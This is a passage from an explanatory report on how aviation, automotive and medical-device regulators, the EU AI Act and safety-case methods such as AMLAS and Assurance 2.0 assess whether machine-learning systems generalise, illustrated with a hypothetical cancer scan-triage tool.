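| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026) | Comments closed on 12 August; still a proposal in September |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA's Notice 2025-07 proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, companies would have to keep their data sets independent, show that their data represent the conditions of use, and define measurable indicators of performance in service. These requirements again mainly describe a process, because companies choose the indicators.

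Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. The second proposal will adapt the general specifications to areas such as aerodromes. Unmanned Airspace had given 2026 as the date for this proposal. EASA's plan for this phase of work runs until 2027, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

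The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has criticised the approach for a different reason. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, because nobody can follow how millions of parameters produce an output. EASA asks instead for an explanation suited to the user. A pilot using a traffic detector needs to know where the other aircraft is and when the camera's view is poor. That kind of explanation doesn't show that the network will recognise the next aircraft, so the evidence for that still has to come from tests.

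### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, in which it agrees with one applicant on how to show that a product meets existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network that replaces a much slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose this function because a wrong suggestion would do little harm, which put it at level D.

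Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules. The issue paper is an agreement on method, not approval of the finished product.

The case is encouraging, but it avoids the hardest part of judging generalisation, which is getting right answers to test against. Collins already had an algorithm for the task, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any flight and compare the network's output with it. No algorithm can supply the right answer for every camera image or medical scan.

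The FAA has also told companies which characteristics of a trained model they should turn into requirements:

- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

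For the scan-triage tool, the expected error would include its miss rate. The FAA doesn't specify a maximum for any of these numbers. An applicant sets the requirements for its own system and shows that the finished product meets them.

This emphasis on the finished product has caused some disagreement over ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is writing with both regulators involved. The development process it sets out resembles EASA's W, and the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on this process at the expense of evaluating the deployed system. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because a careful process can still produce a network that misses gliders, and a final score can be good only because the developers reused the test set too many times.

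Agreement on the aviation standard has been slow. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report that one ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft. The first edition will go no higher than level C and will cover only models trained by supervised learning before they enter use. EASA worries that the standard may come too late to support EASA's own rules.

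Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common standard, companies may have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could make machine learning uneconomic. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan to improve its issue-paper process. The bill concerns electric air taxis and similar aircraft, but companies that use machine learning depend on the same process.

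### Has anyone certified the traffic detector?

Neither regulator appears to have certified PilotEye. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for permission to install it in existing aircraft, and EASA was reviewing it at the same time. A Daedalean roadmap set a target of 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later reported that the company expected approval by early 2025, and by that summer the target was the end of the year.

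The system is at level C and has to pass four audits. In October 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that it had passed two, with the third due to begin that summer. In the FAA's usual sequence, the first two audits examine planning and development and the third examines verification, so the main review of PilotEye's test results was still to finish. AOPA also reported that no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

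In January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean. Aerospace Testing International's report of the sale described Daedalean's technology as "certified" but mentioned no certificate for PilotEye. Gouverneur moved to Destinus's military programmes, although the company said work on civil aviation would continue. A separate application to EASA covers a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, which AIN (2025) described as a test case for both regulators.

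Neither company has published a reason for the delay, so it doesn't show that the network performs badly. Daedalean helped EASA develop the W-shaped process, and the two used this detector as the example in their second project, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. A company without that advantage should probably expect a first application to take at least as long.

### Road hazards without a fault

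ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies when a car brakes hard on an empty motorway because its camera system misidentified a reflection as an obstacle. The older road-vehicle safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a short circuit. Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, improve the system or restrict its use, and then test it in both known and newly discovered scenarios.

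The standard doesn't set one acceptable risk for all vehicles. Developers choose an acceptance criterion and derive a testing target from it. For example, they might accept one injury from false braking per 100 million kilometres. If one false braking in 100 injures somebody, the car can brake falsely once per million kilometres. By the rule of three, the test would need 3 million kilometres without a false braking, instead of 300 million without an injury. As with near-misses, the saving depends entirely on the assumed ratio. If one false braking in 10 caused an injury, the test would have to be ten times as long.

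ISO 21448 combines a process with a numerical target that the developer has to justify. The main doubt is whether it is practical for anyone to meet that target for unknown hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI. Its main contribution here is to treat a data set as a safety-related product with its own life cycle. Developers derive requirements for the data from the vehicle's safety requirements, consider how gaps or wrong labels could cause harm, check the data, and keep them up to date. They also have to test the trained system and explain why the evidence is sufficient. If a data set contained few images of pedestrians with umbrellas at night, the developers would have to show that the system recognises such pedestrians anyway, collect more images, or reduce the risk another way.

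This document sets no pass mark for generalisation either. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard and can be published faster. Neither document is law in itself, but a manufacturer can use both to support an application for approval.

### The United Nations regulation

Many countries base their vehicle rules on regulations from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. Its existing Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, and includes a numerical model of a competent driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the driver needs roughly

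10 × 1.15 + 10² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 18 metres

to avoid a collision, or slightly more when allowing for the time the brakes take to reach full force. The system has to avoid collisions that this driver could avoid. An examiner can check this in a simulator or on a test track. But the model only determines what counts as good enough in one kind of scenario, and a car that passes may still fail to recognise an unusual vehicle.

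The Forum's draft regulation on automated driving systems covers far more situations and relies less on fixed tests. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which the authority audits, and must present a safety case. The authority then confirms some of the claims through track and road tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The overall standard resembles Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard. The regulation prescribes a process and describes the required level of safety in words, but sets no figure for generalisation.

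The Forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. A new regulation normally takes effect about six months after such a vote unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so January 2027 is the earliest realistic date. Manufacturers should confirm the vote and the date in the treaty records before relying on them.

Participating countries that apply the same regulation generally accept each other's approvals. This spares manufacturers the duplication that aviation applicants fear, but one authority's poor judgement can affect many countries. Judging whether a safety case for a neural network is convincing takes much more expertise than measuring a braking distance.

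The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, suggest a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allow manufacturers to use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance that Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. The figure is useful as a target, but a manufacturer would need other evidence to show before launch that its vehicles meet it.

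### American manufacturers certify themselves

In the United States, an aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before it can sell a new design, but a car maker doesn't need approval from the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Since the 1960s, car makers have certified for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards sets a level of driving skill for an automated system, prescribes how to train one, or requires evidence that it generalises.

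NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, by collecting crash reports, opening investigations and requiring recalls. This approach relies on evidence from real driving rather than an official's opinion of a simulation, and it avoids delaying a system that would save lives. But the first reliable evidence of a fault may come from the public, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

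State rules fill part of the gap. California, for instance, requires permits for driverless cars and can restrict where they drive. In states without such a system, a company can deploy a vehicle that meets federal equipment standards without first showing any official how well it drives.

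## What do medical-device regulators and general AI laws ask for?

The company behind the scan-triage tool needs the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States and a certificate from an independent assessor to sell it in the European Union. In both places, the company must provide evidence that the tool works for the patients it is meant for, but neither regulatory system sets a general figure for how well a device must generalise. The FDA cleared most AI devices on the American market on the basis of comparison with an earlier device, and their public summaries often omit even the number of test sites.

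### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices by risk, and the risk class largely determines the route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted the routes that 691 AI devices took between 1995 and 2023:

| Route | Intended for | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 668 |
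| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices of a new type | Safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 3 |

By June 2026 the total had reached about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None of the devices appeared to use generative AI, so a company that builds a tool on a large language model may have no close precedent. The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI devices, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

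To get 510(k) clearance, the maker names a device already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. An AI device can therefore have a predicate that contains no AI. As *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out, this route doesn't require prospective testing, in which researchers collect new cases after planning the study.

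Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of devices, each cleared by comparison with the one before. If nobody tested the first device at a range of hospitals, a later device can match it without such a test.

The FDA partly answers this objection with binding rules for particular types of device. In 2018 it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, through the De Novo route. The evidence included a retrospective study of 300 CT scans. The decision created a category for software that triages medical images, which would include the scan-triage tool. Makers of such software must test enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance for each, with confidence intervals.

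These rules set no minimum sensitivity. Makers of triage software, such as Aidoc, have often used a goal of 80%. Suppose a company has to show that the lower end of its 95% interval is above that goal. A tool that caught 340 of 400 cancers would pass, because its interval starts at about 81%. But it missed 15% of the cancers, so it would fail the fourth hospital's target.

Some programs that help clinicians make decisions don't need FDA review, because Congress has excluded them. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the conditions for this exclusion, for example for some programs that recommend a single course of action. But according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, a program that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the scan-triage tool and its rival would both still need permission.

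### What the 2025 draft guidance adds

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices applies to all three routes and is much more specific about generalisation than the general rules on equivalence. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites from the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data while they build the device. It considers one test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate". The scan-triage tool's original test was internal, so it doesn't meet the recommendations on test sites.

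Three new hospitals would be a clear improvement, but they are still a small sample of hospitals. Suppose the tool's sensitivity were 95%, 93% and 88% at the three. Even if sensitivity varies between hospitals in a regular, bell-shaped way, the 95% range for the next hospital would start at

92 − 4.30 × 3.6 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 74%

Here 92 is the average, 3.6 is the standard deviation and 4.30 is the multiplier for a sample of three. With ten hospitals and the same average and spread, the range would start at about 83%. A buyer learns more from the individual hospitals' results than from the average alone.

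The FDA also asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, equipment make and site. A maker needs enough patients for a statistically firm result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A maker that claims nothing about the unusual cancer could therefore submit very few cases of it. The FDA suggests that makers disclose in the labelling when the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, but it warns that disclosure alone may not adequately protect against a significant risk.

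The draft is stricter about uncertainty than many buyers are. Makers should set their goal and analysis before the study, and usually compare one end of a 95% interval with the goal. The FDA doesn't generally accept a main analysis based only on the measured value. By this standard, the scan-triage tool did not meet the 8% target in its original test. If patients contribute several observations each, the interval must also account for that.

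The draft also covers devices that reject poor-quality images before analysing them. This can make a device look more accurate than it is, because the rejected images may be the difficult ones. For example, suppose a tool rejects 20 of 200 cancer scans and misses 5 of the other 180. Its miss rate appears to be 2.8%, but if it would have missed all 20 rejected cancers, the rate would be 12.5% (25 of 200). The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the device rejected and calculating this worst case.

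For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of American test data than other devices, because medical practice and patients differ between countries.

In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and makers can use another method if it satisfies the law.

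The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put its completion on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, but on 1 October made it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA had already withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Companies therefore have less official advice on clinical evidence than they had in 2025, at least until the new guidance is final.

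### What makers have disclosed

When the FDA authorises a device, it normally publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* examined the summaries for the 691 devices:

| Information | Share of summaries that gave it | Result where given |
|---|---|---|
| Study sites | 18.4% | Median of 4 sites |
| Sample size | 46.7% | Median of 300 |
| How the maker collected the data | 44.1% | 49 of 305 studies were prospective and 4 were partly so |
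| Demographic characteristics | 4.5% | – |

A sample of 300 patients is small for judging sensitivity. If 10% had the disease, as in the scan-triage tool's test, there would be only 30 cases. By the rule of three, a device that caught all 30 could still miss about 10% of cases in the long run.

Disclosure has improved in some respects. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, so a hospital usually couldn't compare a new device with its own target from the summary alone.

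In the most recent count, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to registered trials, 4 of which were retrospective. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, 3 had a linked trial. Across all device types, only 3 devices had a trial whose main outcome was a direct benefit to patients, such as longer survival.

These figures probably understate the amount of testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial like MASAI if the summary didn't link to it. The figure of 3 also doesn't address the fourth hospital's question. A good study of sensitivity at ten new hospitals would be strong evidence of generalisation, although it would not show that anyone lived longer.

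A gap in a summary also doesn't prove that the test was poor, since companies submit much more to the FDA than it publishes. A hospital can't rely on results it hasn't seen, but it can ask the company for them.

### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls* found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled by November 2024, in 182 separate events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

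Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They found 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

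Hardware may explain part of why devices with clinical testing were recalled about a third as often. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to learning. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing study information raised the risk of recall by 39%. The 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase, so the data don't establish that it raised the risk.

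*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, and only 2 of those studies gave information by age group.

Recalls are a poor measure of generalisation. The most common problem reported for recalled devices was use in ways the maker hadn't expected. If the scan-triage tool missed 15% of cancers at one hospital, it might never be recalled, because someone would first have to collect the missed cases and notice that the rate was too high.

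### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works mainly under regulations from 2002. These regulations put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move many of these products into higher classes that require an independent assessment.

In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and the health service try out ways of testing AI devices before the MHRA changes its rules. One pilot project, from the company Newton's Tree, concerned a system that monitors AI tools in hospitals for falling performance. Another, from Philips, used AI to summarise radiology reports. A second group of products followed in 2025.

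The Airlock helps with judging generalisation mainly by providing practical experience of monitoring devices after release. It doesn't set a pass mark, and taking part doesn't mean a product is approved, so the fourth hospital shouldn't treat a company's participation as evidence that its tool works.

### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest of its four classes, so the scan-triage tool would need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law. If a wrong output could lead to death or irreversible harm, the tool could belong in the highest class. The company would have to justify its classification by explaining how much harm a delayed scan could do.

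The manufacturer must decide how much clinical evidence its device needs and justify that amount. It can use evidence from an equivalent device, but only if the two are closely similar technically and clinically and the manufacturer has sufficient access to the other device's data. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to keep collecting clinical evidence after the device goes on sale, unless it can justify not doing so. EU guidance from 2020 lists generalisability among the properties that software makers may need to demonstrate.

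That last duty is especially useful for rare cases. A company that sells to 50 hospitals like the fourth one could collect about 100 cases of the unusual cancer in a year, whereas the fourth hospital alone would see 2. But the regulation doesn't specify how many cases of a rare disease the company must collect.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment.

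Article 10 requires the training set, the tuning set (which the Act calls "validation data") and the test set to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must examine the data for gaps and biases that could cause harm and decide how to deal with them.

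The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. For the scan-triage tool, this could mean including data from hospitals that scan people without symptoms as well as from hospitals that mostly scan patients whose doctors already suspect cancer. The developer doesn't need data from every hospital that might buy the tool. Under another article, the law presumes that a system meets this part of Article 10 if the developer trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where it will be used.

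The Act does not set a minimum number of scans or hospitals. The right amount depends on the task, and a fixed minimum could be misleading because 100,000 scans from one hospital could meet it and still leave out most of the conditions of use. But without a number, a developer and an assessor can disagree about whether three hospitals are "sufficiently representative", and Article 10 provides no way to settle the dispute.

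### Article 15 and the missing detail

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. In the instructions for use, the developer must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it.

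No single figure would suit every system the Act covers, from medical devices to software that ranks job applicants. Even within medicine, missing 8% of cancers may be tolerable when a radiologist reads every scan within a day, but dangerous when nobody else looks at the scan. The EU therefore puts general requirements in the law and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

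Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. The most relevant drafts are prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets, prEN 18283 on bias, and the second part of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness. The Commission originally wanted the set by April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286, on quality management, became the first draft to reach public consultation. At that time the two bodies hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Developers need to check the status of each standard, because following a draft gives them no legal presumption that they comply with the Act. The standards will probably cover how to choose and report measures of accuracy, but they are unlikely to set an acceptable miss rate for a specific use such as cancer detection, because they apply to every industry.

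The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the requirements through an amending law, the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. The requirements now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
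| AI in products that already need independent assessment, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date most likely applies to the scan-triage tool. The Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but this tool puts scans in order and doesn't decide which emergency patients to treat first. A tool already on sale before the requirements apply generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly.

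In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. A developer planning for 2028 should check whether that proposal has become law. The Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence.

### What this means for the scan-triage tool

The company's current evidence falls short of the FDA's draft recommendations and would be hard to defend under the EU rules. A better study would use scans from at least three other hospitals, with a goal and an analysis fixed in advance. Some of the remaining questions depend on the buyer:

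| Issue | What the developer should show | What the fourth hospital must still check |
|---|---|---|
| New sites | Sensitivity and specificity at each new hospital, with intervals | Whether the tool misses at most 33 of the 580 cancers in its own archive |
| Equipment | Results for each make of scanner | Whether those include the scanners it uses now |
| Rare cases | How many it tested, and any known weakness | Whether it can pool cases of the unusual cancer with other hospitals |
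| Cancer rate | How common cancer was in the test | Whether its staff can cope with about 11 flags in 12 being false alarms |
| Use by doctors | Whether the tool gets cancers read sooner | Whether its own radiologists neglect unflagged scans |

A study could satisfy a regulator without answering the hospital's main question. Suppose the company tests 580 cancers, divided almost equally between three new hospitals, and the tool misses 5% at each. The combined result would meet the 8% target, but with only about 193 cancers per hospital, the interval for each would extend to about 9%. The company would have good evidence about the three hospitals together, weaker evidence about each one, and no direct evidence about the fourth.

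The AI Act gives some responsibility to the hospital too. Once the high-risk requirements apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign trained people to oversee it. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the fourth hospital used the tool on children's scans when the developer had approved it only for adults, the hospital could be at fault even if the developer had done everything required.

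The hospital can ask for more than a regulator publishes. Before signing a contract, it should request the test results for each site and scanner, the number of rejected scans, and the full study plan. If the company refuses, the hospital can still run its own archive test, but it will know less about which patients and machines to examine first.

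## How is the evidence combined, and who judges it?

The fourth hospital could soon have a test result, a list of approved scanners, a monitoring plan and a contract, but none of these alone would show that the scan-triage tool is safe enough to use. Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and Britain also requires them for new railway and defence systems. A good safety case makes gaps in the evidence easy to find. But there is little research on whether safety cases lead to better decisions, and the people who write them usually want the system approved.

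### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is a conclusion such as "this aircraft is safe to fly". Smaller claims sit below it, with an argument that explains why they would establish the top one. The writers keep dividing claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result.

The top claim in a safety case has to be precise. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, asks writers to define the aircraft, its equipment, the type of operation, the environment and what counts as acceptably safe. Smaller claims need the same care. For example, "All aircrew are qualified" would be false in most squadrons, because trainees fly too. The manual suggests claiming instead that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, which a squadron can prove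 from its records.

For the scan-triage tool, the top claim might be: "The current version, at its current threshold, is safe enough to order the queue of adult body scans from this hospital's four scanners." Suppose the hospital has set up its rules for using and monitoring the tool but hasn't yet run its archive test. The case would look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
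| The tool misses at most 8% of cancers here | 10 misses in 200 cancers at three other hospitals | No |
| The tool receives only scans inside its operational design domain (ODD) | Tests of a program that rejects files with the wrong scanner model, age or dose | Yes |
| No scan waits more than a day longer because of the tool | Tests of the queue software, including with very long queues | Yes |
| Staff will notice if the tool becomes much worse | A calculation that the running score detects a 15% miss rate after about 46 cancers on average | Yes |
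| Nobody changes the tool without a new test | The contract and a weekly check of the software version | Yes |

The 8% claim fails because the interval for the miss rate extends to 9.0% and none of the 200 cancers came from this hospital. In a safety case, the top claim needs all five passes, whereas four might look like a good result on a checklist. The hospital therefore can't accept the top claim until the archive test shows at most 33 misses in 580 cancers.

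The hospital could also make a smaller claim, such as that the tool is safe enough for a three-month trial on one scanner. It would then have to show only that a bad tool would do little harm, which the one-day limit helps to show, and would not have to meet the 8% target. Narrowing the claim is reasonable if the hospital keeps to the narrower use, but it becomes an excuse if the hospital later extends the trial to all four scanners without the missing evidence.

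### AMLAS, step by step

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages. Each ends with a ready-made pattern of argument, which the developers complete with their own evidence:

| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the scan-triage tool |
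|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet | Moving cancers up the queue, given that radiologists read every scan |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable performance and robustness | A miss rate of at most 8%, even if the patient lies at a slight angle |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Scans from the scanner models that the hospital uses |
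| 4. Learning | Build several versions, test them, choose one and record the reasons | The choice of network and threshold |
| 5. Verification | Have people independent of the developers test the chosen version on unseen data | The archive test |
| 6. Deployment | Install it, test the whole system and plan for wrong outputs | The silent run and the one-day limit |

AMLAS requires three separate data sets: development data (the training and tuning sets), internal test data for comparing versions, and verification data that the developers never see.

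Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the system fail. The team's tests should include difficult combinations that a representative sample would rarely contain, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. The hospital would still need a representative sample to check the 8% target.

The quality of the diagnoses matters too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first settled each label by majority vote and later by discussing their disagreements. The same model's errors fell by 30% when measured against the second set of labels. A hospital that checks the tool against hasty diagnoses could reject it for mistakes its own doctors made.

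AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so the hospital can't use it to check whether 8% is the right target. It also deals mainly with systems that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a complete worked example for a system that brakes for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method produces. The system ran in a simulator under very restricted conditions, so the example shows that developers can follow the method, but not that a car that passes would be safe on a real road.

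### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It covers the whole product, whereas AMLAS covers only the learning component. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a 281-page document about the quality of the safety argument and quotes Phil Koopman, one of its main developers: "We're not standardizing the product."

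The standard's most useful addition is its long lists of hazards and conditions for the writers of a safety case to consider. A similar list for medical scans might include implants, mislabelled files and network failures. The standard also requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements during use that could show that a claim in the safety case is false.

The lists can't include hazards that nobody has thought of, like the traffic cone that a network mistook for a helicopter. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600* describes the standard's lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

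### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

A safety case can be persuasive because its writers collected only favourable evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to prevent this. In this method, writers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false. For instance, if the tool missed 9 of the first 50 cancers in its silent run, the 8% claim would probably be wrong. Others only weaken the support for a claim. If the cancer registry leaves out patients who have moved away, the archive test may overlook some of the tool's misses.

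*Assurance 2.0* (2020) also recommends counter-cases, in which somebody argues against the system. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes.

Another check is to ask whether all the sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. With the scan-triage tool, this could happen if radiologists grew careless with scans the tool didn't flag and missed cancers they would previously have found. The one-day limit would not help, because they would read those scans on time but badly. The hospital therefore needs a sixth sub-claim, that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. It could test this by mixing old scans with known cancers into the queue.

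Some doubts will remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI developer's claim that its monitoring detects all new kinds of cyberattack within a day. The developer has to disprove any reason to doubt this claim, reduce the problem, or record it as a residual doubt. Whoever approves the system must knowingly accept the residual doubts, but the method sets no limit on how much doubt is acceptable. At the hospital, the tool's performance on the unusual cancer would be a residual doubt, and someone with the authority to accept it should sign for it.

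### Can confidence be a number?

A single figure for confidence would let a hospital compare safety cases or set a minimum. If dᵢ is the probability that sub-claim i is false, and the top claim is true whenever all the sub-claims are, then:

P(all sub-claims are true) ≥ 1 − Σ dᵢ

If the hospital is 95% certain of each of five sub-claims, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If the sub-claims fail independently, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they would all fail for the same reason, it could be as high as 95%. To guarantee at least 95% however the failures are related, the hospital would need to be 99% certain of each sub-claim.

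The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are often guesses. The archive test gives statistical support for the 8% claim, but no experiment gives the probability that a supplier will never change the software without notice. According to slides by Rushby (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. They found that such methods could give implausible results and that their proponents usually offered an illustrative example rather than a controlled test. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate probabilities only after checking that the argument is sound.

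*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which counts how many of the known doubts the writers have resolved. A case with nine out of ten doubts resolved could be weaker than one with seven out of ten, because its one remaining doubt could be whether the tool meets its 8% target, while the other case's three could be trivial. Writers could also improve their score by adding doubts that are easy to resolve.

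A possible catastrophe would call for very high confidence, which is even harder to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether any practical method can justify it. The hospital doesn't need such high confidence for its decision, and it would learn more from a list of unresolved doubts than from a total score.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that developers start from the conclusion that their system is safe and then look for support. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe.

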